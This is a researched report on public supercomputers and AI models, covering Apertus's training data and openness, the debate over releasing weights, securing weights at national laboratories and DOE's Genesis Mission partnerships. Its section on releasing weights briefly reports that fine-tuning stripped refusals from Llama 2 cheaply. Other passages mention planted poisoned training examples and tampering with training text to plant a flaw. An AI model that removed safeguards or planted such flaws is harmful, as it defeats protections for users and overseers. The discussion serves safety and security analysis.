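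The method has some gaps. The team treated a site's text as usable if the site had gone offline or had no robots.txt. It also did not check sites below the top million in each group. A newspaper can block crawlers on its own site, but not on another site that has copied its articles. Most of the web text in Apertus therefore comes from owners who had not objected, which is weaker than permission. The team used a stricter test for computer code and included only code whose licence permitted reuse.

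The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with markers. It found these by their format, a method that would not work for names or descriptions of people's lives. It skipped this step for code and mathematics, where too many harmless strings look like personal data.

Another filter targeted abusive text. The researchers trained classifiers for nine languages on examples of racist, sexist, violent and similar material, and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. They did not apply this filter to code, mathematics or two collections of educational pages. None of these filters targeted dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon.

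The Goldfish method, which the team used to limit memorisation, left about one in fifty tokens (0.3 trillion of 15 trillion) out of the error calculation. A passage of 500 tokens therefore has about ten gaps. If the model could predict each missing token correctly half the time, it would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. Missing tokens in common phrases are easier to predict, so the model is more likely to fill every gap in a passage full of such phrases.

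The team published base and chat versions of both sizes of Apertus, intermediate checkpoints, the training code, its tests and its fine-tuning data. For pre-training, it published scripts that rebuild the text from public collections. It also released the book extracts and the small set of "poisoned" examples that it had planted in the training text. Outside researchers can therefore study how known bad data affects a model with 70 billion weights.

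### What private labs disclose

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers released open-source training code for four of them and no training code for 80. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, the size of the training data or how long training took. The sample comes from Epoch AI's hand-picked list, and 87 of the 95 models came from companies alone, so it provides very little evidence about public laboratories.

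*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, from the source of the training data to protection for whistleblowers. Seven companies filled in reports about themselves, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. The average score was 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers made the test harder, replaced more than half the items and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

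Offering weights for download did not guarantee a good score either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offered them but averaged 30, below the average for all 13 companies.

Wan and colleagues excluded universities and non-profits, so Apertus has no score. The table below uses the findings of both indexes to compare Apertus with the large closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It leaves out the open-weight models that OpenAI and Google also release.

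| Item | Apertus 1.0 | Large closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Kept private; users send requests to the company's servers |
| Number of weights | 8 billion and 70 billion | Often undisclosed |
| Size of training data | 15 trillion tokens | Often undisclosed |
| Sources of training data | Named, with scripts to rebuild the text | Among the least disclosed topics |
| Training code | Published | Kept private |
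| Length of training | March to early August 2025 | Often undisclosed |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Published | Kept private |
| Safety tests | Results published | Results usually published, often with too little detail to repeat them |
| How people use the model | Downloads and some named users | Among the least disclosed topics |

The Apertus team discloses far more than private labs do about how it built its model, but private labs can know more about how their models are used after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count users, see what they ask for and block accounts. The Apertus team can't do this for people who run the model on their own machines. More than a third of the index's items concern use after release, so a fully open model from a public laboratory could lose points there because its developers don't have the information.

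### Where public research is closed

Proprietary projects on DOE machines go through the same peer review as open ones, and the reviewers may work at universities, foreign institutions or other companies. INCITE does not allow confidential information in its online form, so a company that wants reviewers to see such information must contact the programme at least a month before the deadline and arrange a non-disclosure agreement.

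Export controls separately limit who may receive certain technical information, and showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. A project can use export-controlled software or data and still get free computing time as open research. Its researchers may be able to publish their findings but not everything others would need to reproduce them.

A language model can repeat parts of its training text, so a laboratory that trained one on classified documents would have to treat the weights as classified too and could not publish them.

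The Genesis Mission brings open science, company secrets and security work into one programme. In the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump directed the Secretary of Energy to set up a shared platform with supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models for particular sciences. Section 3 covers open, proprietary and government data, and requires the platform to comply with classification, privacy and intellectual property rules.

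Section 5 covers work with outside partners, which must "preserve the security of Federal research assets and maximize public benefit". The Secretary must write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and policies on who owns inventions, who may license them and how to protect trade secrets. The policies must also cover discoveries from experiments that AI directs. The Secretary must vet partners before they use the data, models or computers, and partners must follow strict access rules.

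The order neither requires nor forbids the release of a model's weights, code or training data, so whether they are released depends on the Secretary's policies and the agreements with each partner. The order sets deadlines for listing computers and datasets and for demonstrating the platform, but none for the policies on ownership and licensing.

The Secretary must also report to the President every year on the mission's results, including its publications and partnerships. The first report was due by 24 November 2026. The order does not require a public version. Outsiders can't use the order to demand more openness in court, because Section 7 rules out enforceable rights.

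### The dispute over releasing weights

The first argument for releasing weights is that independent researchers can check the model. When researchers study a closed model through a company's servers, the company may monitor their work or cut off their access. Tan and colleagues argue that researchers often can't tell which version they are testing or whether it behaves the same way for ordinary users. With a downloaded model, they can repeat a test on the same weights years later and examine the model's internals as well as its answers.

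Releasing a model also lets others reuse it. AI Singapore could build its Southeast Asian model on Apertus without asking a company for permission or worrying that the company might withdraw it. A public office with confidential papers can also run Apertus on its own computers.

Weights alone don't provide all these benefits. Tan and colleagues, who support open models, point out that most people lack the hardware and engineers to run a large one. Without the training data, researchers can observe what a model does but often can't explain why. They propose that governments pay to run and improve open models as well as train them. Tan works for Public AI, which runs Apertus, and for Current AI, which has built a chatbot on it. That is a reason for some caution about this proposal, though the practical obstacles are real.

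The main argument against releasing a model is that developers can't take it back. If a company discovers that criminals are misusing a model on its servers, it can block them, change the model or switch it off. It can't do any of this if they run a copy on their own computers. The Apertus team faces a mild version of this problem because it can't delete someone's personal data from copies that people have already downloaded. Instead, it advises users in the model card to check regularly for a filter to apply to the model's output.

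People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. Developers usually use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, after it has learned nearly everything it knows. More fine-tuning can undo the refusals and leave the knowledge in place. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including the version with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 with one GPU.

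Dangerous knowledge is harder to add by fine-tuning if the model never learned it in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons before training a model with about 7 billion weights. The model resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material much better than models with ordinary safeguards, but it could still use dangerous information included in a question. At a public laboratory, the team that chooses the training text has to take this precaution before an expensive run begins.

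Tan and colleagues also concede that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because volunteers and poorly funded teams can't pay for long-term safety work. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that Apertus can produce false and abusive answers. They advise organisations to adapt and test it extensively before using it, but anyone who downloads the model can ignore that advice.

As a middle course, a laboratory can give a model's weights to selected outside researchers under contract. They can study the model much more closely than they could through a server, and the number of copies stays small. But the laboratory chooses who examines its model, and small companies and public offices get nothing they can use.

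### How much depends on the model's ability

The risk of releasing a model depends on what it adds to the models people can already download. Apertus 1.5 is well behind Llama 3.3 and Gemma 4 in science, mathematics and programming, so a criminal who wanted help with a cyberattack would have little reason to choose it. Keeping it private would prevent hardly any harm and would remove most of its value to researchers and speakers of small languages, so the case for releasing a general model at this level is strong.

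It becomes much weaker for a public model that would be the most capable one available for download. EUROPA's organisers have promised exactly this combination, a model "at the forefront of global AI capabilities" that anyone can have. The computing grant makes the first half of that promise doubtful. EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winner up to 2.5% of its capacity for a year. Going by chip counts and makers' ratings, EuroHPC's four largest GPU machines have a combined 16-bit peak of about 37 exaflops. At 31% utilisation, the grant would provide

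$$0.025 \times (37 \times 10^{18}) \times 0.31 \times (3.15 \times 10^{7}) \approx 9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is about a third more than Apertus used and less than 2% of the estimate for Grok 4. The consortium could add its own computing, but with the grant alone it is unlikely to produce a model that raises new dangers.

Scientific models need to be judged separately because general test scores don't measure what they can do. A small model trained on unusual laboratory data could be better than any chatbot at designing a virus or a toxic chemical. National laboratories have this kind of data, and the Genesis Mission is meant to train models on it. A laboratory would have to test such a model for those specific dangers before deciding whether to publish it.

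Several private labs have published thresholds of dangerous ability at which they would add safeguards or hold a model back. INCITE's policies, EuroHPC's general conditions and the Genesis order contain no such threshold. Individual laboratories may have stricter rules. Classification and export controls would stop some releases, but they depend mainly on what information a model contains or who receives it. A very capable model trained entirely on public text could pass both checks and still be dangerous to release.

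## Who may log in, what is classified and how weights are protected

Weights that a team withholds are only as secure as the machine that stores them. Supercomputers for open research have thousands of users, many of them abroad, while the classified machines at the NNSA laboratories run on networks with no connection to the internet. The large public models have so far come from open machines, where most developers planned to publish the weights anyway.

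### Getting an account on an open machine

Oak Ridge's published rules illustrate the checks at an open laboratory. To use Frontier, a researcher must be on an approved project, and their institution must sign a user agreement. The researcher then proves their identity and receives a token that shows a constantly changing login code, so a stolen password is not enough to get in.

Foreign citizens face more checks. DOE requires its laboratories to approve their access to sites, information and technology, and to look more closely at people from countries the government considers a security risk. A foreign student at an American university can still work on Frontier if the laboratory approves.

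Oak Ridge's export-control office also reviews each project before it starts. A team with one foreign member may need an export licence for data that its American members can use freely. A general language model rarely raises this problem because its training text is mostly public, but a model trained on reactor codes or rocket-engine designs could.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule placing export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. In May it announced that it would scrap the rule before companies had to comply. Apertus would have been exempt both because its weights are public and because its training used about a fifteenth of that many operations.

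Oak Ridge does not allow classified information, certain sensitive but unclassified nuclear information, or any work on designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on Frontier. Health records and some export-controlled data need a separate set-up with stronger protection.

After logging in, users share the login nodes and the file system. A training job has its compute nodes to itself, but its checkpoints are stored on disks that everyone uses, where only access permissions keep other people out. The centre also has to let users compile and run their own programs, which a bank or a ministry would normally forbid, so staff can't block every program they don't recognise.

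### The break-ins of May 2020

In May 2020, intruders got into academic supercomputers in several European countries. On 11 May the operators of ARCHER, then Britain's national research supercomputer, blocked access after finding a break-in on its login nodes. Centres in the German state of Baden-Württemberg took several clusters offline the same day. Within a week, Jülich, the Leibniz centre near Munich and CSCS in Switzerland had also cut off outside users.

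The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, reported that the intruders had used stolen login credentials to move from one centre to another. Researchers often hold accounts at several centres and connect between them, so a break-in at one can expose the others. The intruders mined Monero, a cryptocurrency, at some sites, but EGI's team did not know what they wanted at the rest. Some people speculated that they were spying on COVID-19 research, but nobody has published evidence of it.

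ARCHER stayed offline for more than a week, and its users had to replace their passwords and keys. For a project like Apertus, with a fixed release date and two months of pure computing to fit in, a shutdown that long would probably do more harm than if someone copied weights the team planned to publish anyway. Tampering would be worse than either, because an intruder who secretly changed the training text could introduce a flaw into the model that every later user would download.

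A team with secret weights would have had much more to lose in the 2020 intrusions, because at some sites the intruders gained administrator access, which overrides the permissions that separate users' files.

CSCS has since tightened its logins by issuing keys that expire after a day and requiring a second proof of identity to get one. This makes a stolen key much less useful, but it doesn't stop legitimate users from misusing their own accounts.

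### The US guidance for supercomputers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, finished its security guidance for supercomputers in May 2026. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), who wrote it, include staff from Argonne, Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia and several universities. They list training AI models as one use of these machines, and protecting models as a reason to secure the machines.

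NIST keeps a catalogue of security controls, such as rules for managing accounts and recording who did what. It has assembled three standard sets of these controls for federal systems, called the low, moderate and high baselines. The new guidance is an "overlay" that starts from the moderate baseline and explains how 60 controls should work on a supercomputer.

Ordinary security advice often suits supercomputers poorly. Scanning every file for harmful software is reasonable on an office computer but slow on a file system of several hundred petabytes. Monitoring software that briefly delays one node can delay a whole training job. An earlier NIST publication, *High-Performance Computing Security* by Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, therefore divides a supercomputer into four zones, for user access, management, computing and storage. A centre can then put its heaviest checks where people log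 in and keep the computing zone fast.

NIST intends the moderate baseline for systems where a breach would do serious harm, and the high baseline for those where the harm could be severe or catastrophic. Moderate is a sensible starting point for climate models or for Apertus. If a frontier model could do catastrophic damage in the wrong hands, a centre that trained one would need to start from the high baseline, which the overlay wasn't written for.

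### Separate networks at the weapons laboratories

US law puts information about the design of nuclear weapons in a separate category called Restricted Data, which is classified from the moment someone creates it, without any decision by an official. To see Restricted Data at the Secret level, a person needs a reason to know the particular subject and DOE's Q clearance, which involves a long background investigation and normally requires US citizenship.

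NNSA laboratories keep this information on separate networks. Livermore ran El Capitan on an open network for early scientific work before moving it to a classified one in 2025, and kept a smaller sister machine, Tuolumne, for unclassified research. A December 2024 law also bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public parts of NNSA laboratories unless the government grants a waiver.

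A middle layer handles sensitive information that isn't classified. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a separate copy of ChatGPT, running in the laboratory's own section of Microsoft's cloud, where staff can ask questions they should not type into the public version.

Getting software onto a classified network is slow because staff have to check each piece and bring it across, whereas an engineer on an open machine can download a correction in seconds. Anything that leaves the classified network needs a review to check for secrets. On such a network, the Apertus engineers would have had to carry in every corrected driver, compiler and library, and could not have sent Nvidia a crash report without a review.

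In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud authorised across its sites for Secret Restricted Data, which it set up with Amazon Web Services. Amazon had begun offering US agencies a cloud for other Secret data nine years earlier, in 2017. The new cloud will connect NNSA's scattered laboratories and plants and host the agency's first Genesis Mission projects.

### OpenAI's weights on Venado

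Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, is the best-documented case of a private lab's weights on a classified government machine. It has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, about a quarter as many as Alps. Los Alamos installed it in 2024 and first used it for open science, such as research on materials and electricity grids.

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced an agreement on 30 January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) said the company would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model", one of its models that reason at length before answering. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said Venado would move to a secure, classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it.

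In May, OpenAI representatives brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating reported from the lab for Vox. OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April.

By 28 August 2025, o3 was running on Venado, on the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed the study of ageing plutonium and guardrails against biological threats among the planned uses. The acting head of NNSA said the agency was already using its computers and AI to analyse diagnostic data, plan experiments and run its facilities better.

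OpenAI and Los Alamos described the nuclear work differently. OpenAI wrote about reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. Los Alamos officials told Vox that they also hoped AI could help improve the weapons, for example by finding a high explosive that is less likely to go off if dropped. The two accounts are compatible, since a safer explosive also makes the weapons more secure, but the officials described a broader purpose than OpenAI's announcement suggested.

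These statements all describe researchers using a finished model, with no mention of anyone training o3 further on weapons data. If the laboratory did that training, the new weights would probably become classified, and OpenAI could not take them back to its ordinary offices.

OpenAI presumably can't watch for misuse or block accounts on a network with no outside connection, so it depends on the agreed uses and the laboratory's own supervision.

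Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised at "how fast people became dependent on it". But the move cut off several scientific projects that had been running on the open machine.

### Mission and Vision

In October 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced two machines, Mission and Vision, which the computer maker HPE will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Mission will run only classified work and replace Crossroads, which has no GPUs. Nvidia says Mission will have GPU nodes and 2,300 separate CPUs. Vision will run unclassified work, taking over the role Venado had before its move, and will have AI capabilities similar to Mission's.

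The delivery dates have slipped. In August 2025 the laboratory expected a new AI machine for basic science, probably Vision, in 2026. In October it expected both machines in 2027. By July 2026, NNSA (2026) expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028, with the first CPU server due that summer for testing.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should probably stop. The report covers 38 ways someone might obtain the weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

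| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
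| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The private labs OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to an early December Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta) summarises the same report as placing them below level 3. The discrepancy is hard to settle because the rating comes from two unnamed people and the reviews are not public. On either reading, the companies could not reliably keep out a capable government.

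*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security start-up Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026, reached the company's internal code and left a harmless proposed change as proof. A company may guard its weights much more closely than its code, but a state has far more resources than a start-up.

Nobody has published a rating for a public supercomputer, so the next two ratings are inferences. An open-science centre is probably at about level 2. It has thousands of users who run their own programs, and in 2020 intruders with stolen credentials got into several centres within days. Logins have improved since then, but NIST's guidance for these machines still starts from the assumption that a breach would do moderate harm.

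A classified network at an NNSA laboratory is probably at level 4 against outsiders, and possibly higher. Foreign governments have wanted American weapon designs since the 1940s, and the laboratories built their defences against them. Level 5 is doubtful. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get American AI systems to that level, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of the requirements, came out only in 2026. A laboratory can protect documents and simulations extremely well and still lack protections designed for AI chips and the software that runs on them.

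The laboratories have also had security failures. In 2006, police on a drugs raid near Los Alamos found classified documents from the laboratory in the home of a contractor's former employee. In July 2025, hackers got into some NNSA systems through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. DOE said that few systems were affected, and there were no reports of classified information being lost. Keeping secrets on a separate network helps protect them from break-ins like the one in 2025, but it doesn't stop an insider from taking classified material home, as happened in 2006.

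### What the Genesis Mission order requires

The Genesis Mission's shared platform is meant to connect all these layers. Scientific American reports that the platform's AI will also search DOE's archive of classified experiments and weapons tests.

The order's security requirements are general. Under section 3(b) in the Federal Register, the Secretary of Energy must run the platform in line with classification rules, federal cybersecurity standards and security requirements for the supply chain (the companies that provide the hardware and software). The plan for bringing in outside datasets, due within 120 days, must include cybersecurity measures that match the risk.

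Section 5(c) of the order requires access rules for outside partners to be "uniform and stringent" and to cover export controls. It also requires the vetting of everyone who asks to use the platform to meet "the highest standards". The order sets no deadline for either requirement.

LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the order's security requirements do not refer to any new or existing regulations. The order also has no separate rule for weights and does not mention RAND's levels. "Uniform" rules will be hard to write for a platform that includes both Frontier, which has foreign users, and machines that only people with a Q clearance may use. If the Secretary applies the strictest standard everywhere, many university researchers will lose access. A looser common standard would leave the most sensitive models dependent on each laboratory's extra rules.

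Officials sometimes classify a collection of individually harmless facts because together they reveal a secret. A model trained on thousands of unclassified nuclear reports could combine such facts for anyone who asks. Reviewing the reports one at a time would not catch this, so someone with a clearance would have to test the finished model.

### Would a national laboratory guard weights better?

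Some people want governments to take over the protection of frontier models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that private labs could not protect their weights from China and that the most advanced work would have to move into a government project. National laboratories are an obvious place to run such a project.

The NNSA laboratories have protections that companies would struggle to copy. They employ thousands of people whose backgrounds the government has investigated, and they can refuse entry to anyone else. Armed guards protect the sites. DOE's own counterintelligence office has staff at the laboratories who look for foreign spies. Someone who passes on Restricted Data can go to prison for life. That penalty would not automatically cover a frontier model, because weights that a company trained on public text are not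 Restricted Data. The government would first have to own or control the weights, and then decide to classify them.

Only the classified systems have these advantages. Weights on an open machine such as Frontier would probably be less safe than on a private lab's own cluster.

Slow deployment is a serious weakness. Seven months passed between OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos and the announcement that o3 was running on the classified network, which came three weeks after OpenAI had released GPT-5. People who only want to use a model can tolerate that delay, but it would cripple a team trying to build the next one, because such a team changes its software every day.

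The classified laboratories also lack the hardware to train the largest models. In December 2025, OpenAI had roughly 680 times as much AI computing power as Venado. At the speed of the Apertus run, Venado would take about twenty years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. El Capitan is much faster but is occupied with weapons work, and Mission will also mainly support weapons simulations.

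Staff may be even harder to find than chips. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens and could not normally get a Q clearance. Those eligible would wait months for one, then work for less money and have fewer people to talk to. Aric Hagberg, who leads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that in AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

Besides the weights, a rival might want the methods and know-how that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways in which these could leak. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation. The weapons laboratories have long experience of limiting who may discuss what, but such limits slow research and would be hard to impose on a field where people change jobs often and many ideas are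 already public.

A rival can also imitate a model without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the first one's output, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI said that Chinese AI companies were doing this with American models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). The model on Venado is safe from this because only people with a clearance can query it. OpenAI can't protect its public service this way, because the service has to answer questions from the public.

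Venado is weak evidence that laboratories can keep a frontier model safe, because OpenAI still had o3 on its own systems and a thief could target the company instead of Los Alamos. A laboratory's security makes a real difference only if the laboratory holds the only copy of the weights or every other copy is equally well protected. Almost no model with paying customers meets either condition. A model that its developer had decided not to release, or one trained on classified data, could.

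Even then, a laboratory might not be the only choice. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos will run AI chips in data centres accredited for secret intelligence work. If they succeed, a private lab could rent much of the physical protection that a weapons laboratory offers, with newer hardware, but it would face the same shortage of cleared staff.

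## Partnerships with chip makers and AI companies

Governments have long bought supercomputers from companies. Since 2025 DOE has also asked companies to help pay for some of its machines, in return for part of the computing time.

### From buying to sharing

Under the older method, a laboratory lists what it needs, including how fast the new machine must run a set of scientific programs, and invites companies to bid. The winner builds the machine, the laboratory tests it, and the government buys it. DOE bought Frontier this way. In 2019 it agreed to a contract worth about $600 million with the computer maker Cray, which HPE bought later that year. Researchers got full access to Frontier in 2023, and the builders kept no share of the computing time.

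Partnering with a chip maker is slow and doesn't protect a laboratory from its supplier's problems. Argonne announced Aurora in 2015 for delivery in 2018, but Intel cancelled the chip planned for the machine. The redesigned machine opened to researchers in January 2025.

In October 2025 DOE announced four machines on different terms: Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne. A DOE official told Reuters that the department would host the Oak Ridge computers, the companies would provide them and the capital, and both would share the computing power. DOE still buys some machines mainly for its own use. NNSA, for example, is buying Mission only for classified work, so its makers probably couldn't reserve computing time on it for their customers.

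### Lux: half for science, half for sale

Lux has the clearest terms of the four. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says AMD is "co-investing" with DOE and that the laboratory runs the machine for DOE. Half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, and the other half go to paying partners, who can keep their results private. AMD will use some of the paid time to develop and test its own products and will offer another portion to new public or private partners.

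A partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run 400 of the machine's roughly 500 nodes for 18 days. The paid half totals 875,000 node-hours every six months, enough for five customers buying the minimum, or fewer after AMD takes its share.

Even the smallest purchase is large compared with most public training runs. Each node has eight GPUs with a 16-bit peak of about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. At the 31% utilisation of the Apertus run, the minimum would provide

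$$175{,}000 \times 8 \times 3600 \times (2.5 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.31 \approx 3.9 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or about 60% of the computing used for Apertus. The Genesis half provides ten times as much in a year, but many more teams may want it. If all 297 Genesis projects used Lux and shared the time equally, each would get about 5,900 node-hours a year, a thirtieth of the smallest amount that a company can buy for six months.

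It is less clear how much AMD has paid and who legally owns the hardware. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist at the storage company VAST Data, understands that AMD will buy its time from the laboratory at a price that covers the cost. If he is right, AMD may be more like a large customer that commits early than a part-owner.

The plan for Lux also changed. In October 2025, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) described Lux as using Oracle's cloud infrastructure. Lockwood noticed that all references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026. Lux was due to arrive around then, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*, and it went live in November.

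Thirteen months from announcement to operation is still less than a third of the time Frontier took. This is partly because Lux has about a tenth as many accelerators and uses a chip that AMD was already selling. Frontier's builders had to wait for chips that did not exist when they signed the contract.

Discovery, the second Oak Ridge machine, is due in 2028 and will succeed Frontier. HPE will build it with AMD's MI430X accelerators. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, describes Lux and Discovery as parts of one $1 billion deal. That sum includes public and private money, but the partners have not disclosed the split. Oak Ridge had already opened ordinary bidding for Frontier's successor in 2024, so the Discovery purchase may be closer to a traditional procurement than the announcement suggested.

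### Equinox is late and Solstice has no date

The Argonne deal includes Nvidia and Oracle. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), Oracle would immediately give DOE researchers access to AI chips it already had. The partners would then install two systems at Argonne, first Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and later Solstice, with 100,000 GPUs.

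DOE said that work on Equinox would begin at once, and *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025) reported that delivery was scheduled for the first half of 2026. Equinox almost certainly missed that date. In May 2026, the news site gentic.news described it as "now being stood up" in a report on a talk by Energy Secretary Chris Wright. Two Argonne National Laboratory web pages describe less progress. *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists both machines as "in the planning stages", and *Genesis Mission* describes them as in early development.

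Those two pages are undated and may not have reflected the progress of construction. Better evidence comes from Oak Ridge, where Lux opened in November. Amir reported at the time that Lux was the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, which would be wrong if Equinox had already been running. Some Equinox hardware may be in place, but the machine was probably at least four months late by then.

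DOE gave no delivery date or cost for Solstice and did not answer Marshall's questions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes it as a 200-megawatt system, about two thirds of what xAI's Colossus needed in early 2025. The original plan called for Blackwell chips, but the design has apparently changed. *Powering the Next American Century*, daily.dev's summary of Nvidia's account of the May talk, gives Solstice 100,000 chips of the newer Vera Rubin generation and a speed of 5,000 exaflops, or 50 petaflops per chip. That speed is for four-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for running finished models. Rubin chips would train models faster than Blackwell chips, but Nvidia was only beginning to ship them in 2026, which suggests that Solstice will not be finished soon.

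Lockwood wrote that it was unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be or exactly what research it was for. Argonne has since given its campus as the location of both machines. The question of who is paying matters more. Solstice would cost $3.5 billion at the estimated price per chip of Colossus, and newer chips are more expensive. DOE's Office of Science has a total budget of about $8 billion a year, so either the companies are paying most of the bill or DOE will pay over many years.

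A company that pays most of the cost will presumably want a large share of the computing time. If DOE got half the chips, the Grok 4-sized run estimated earlier at about 80 days on all of Solstice would take about 160 days. That is still within nine months, but the run would use DOE's entire share.

| Machine | Who pays | Who owns it | Who gets the time | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
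| Lux | DOE and AMD | Not stated; Oak Ridge runs it for DOE | Half Genesis Mission, half AMD and other paying partners | Live since November |
| Discovery | Public and private money, split not announced | Not stated | Not announced | Due in 2028 |
| Equinox | DOE, Nvidia and Oracle, split not announced | Not stated | Government and industry, shares not announced | Late; probably not yet running |
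| Solstice | As for Equinox | Not stated | As for Equinox | Planned, no delivery date |

Argonne is also getting three smaller Nvidia systems called Minerva, Janus and Tara. They come through an older partnership that includes HPE and the technology supplier WWT, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Minerva and Tara are for running models, and Janus is for teaching people to use AI and supercomputers.

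### How the Genesis Mission is organised

President Trump's order of 24 November 2025 gave DOE 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific and technical challenges and 90 days to list the computers it could use. The department had to choose the first datasets and models within 120 days and review its laboratories' ability to run robotic experiments within 240 days. It had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one of the challenges.

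The Department of Energy's under secretary for science, Darío Gil, directs the mission. The national laboratories work in five teams: data, infrastructure, models, national challenges, and partnerships with companies and universities. Together they are building the mission's shared platform, the American Science and Security Platform. One part of it, the American Science Cloud, should let a researcher at one laboratory find data at another, train a model on it and run simulations without learning a new system each time.

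Companies and universities join the Genesis Mission through the Genesis Mission Consortium. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, counted more than 340 members in July, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. Burt dates the consortium's creation to May, while Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, dates it to February. The consortium's working groups cover AI models and their validation, data standards, computing and cloud infrastructure, and robotics.

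In October 2026, 11 partners promised the consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million. The laboratories can't spend these sums as they like, although Wilkinson calls them investments. For example, two thirds of a separate $60 million pledge that Microsoft made in July is credit for its own cloud and AI services over three years, and the rest is help with using them. Credits also usually cost a company less than their face value, because that value includes its profit margin.

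At a summit in July, a White House official said the federal government had also committed more than $5 billion to expanding the Genesis Mission, and the Department of Energy (DOE) announced the first 278 projects. By October there were 297, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The October round included 12 larger awards totaling $159 million and averaging about $13 million each. For example, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a simulation of its experimental fusion device, and the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and train models on it.

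Under a $293 million funding call, DOE also required large teams to include a private partner and encouraged small teams to do so. Wilkinson reports that more companies took part in the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profits.

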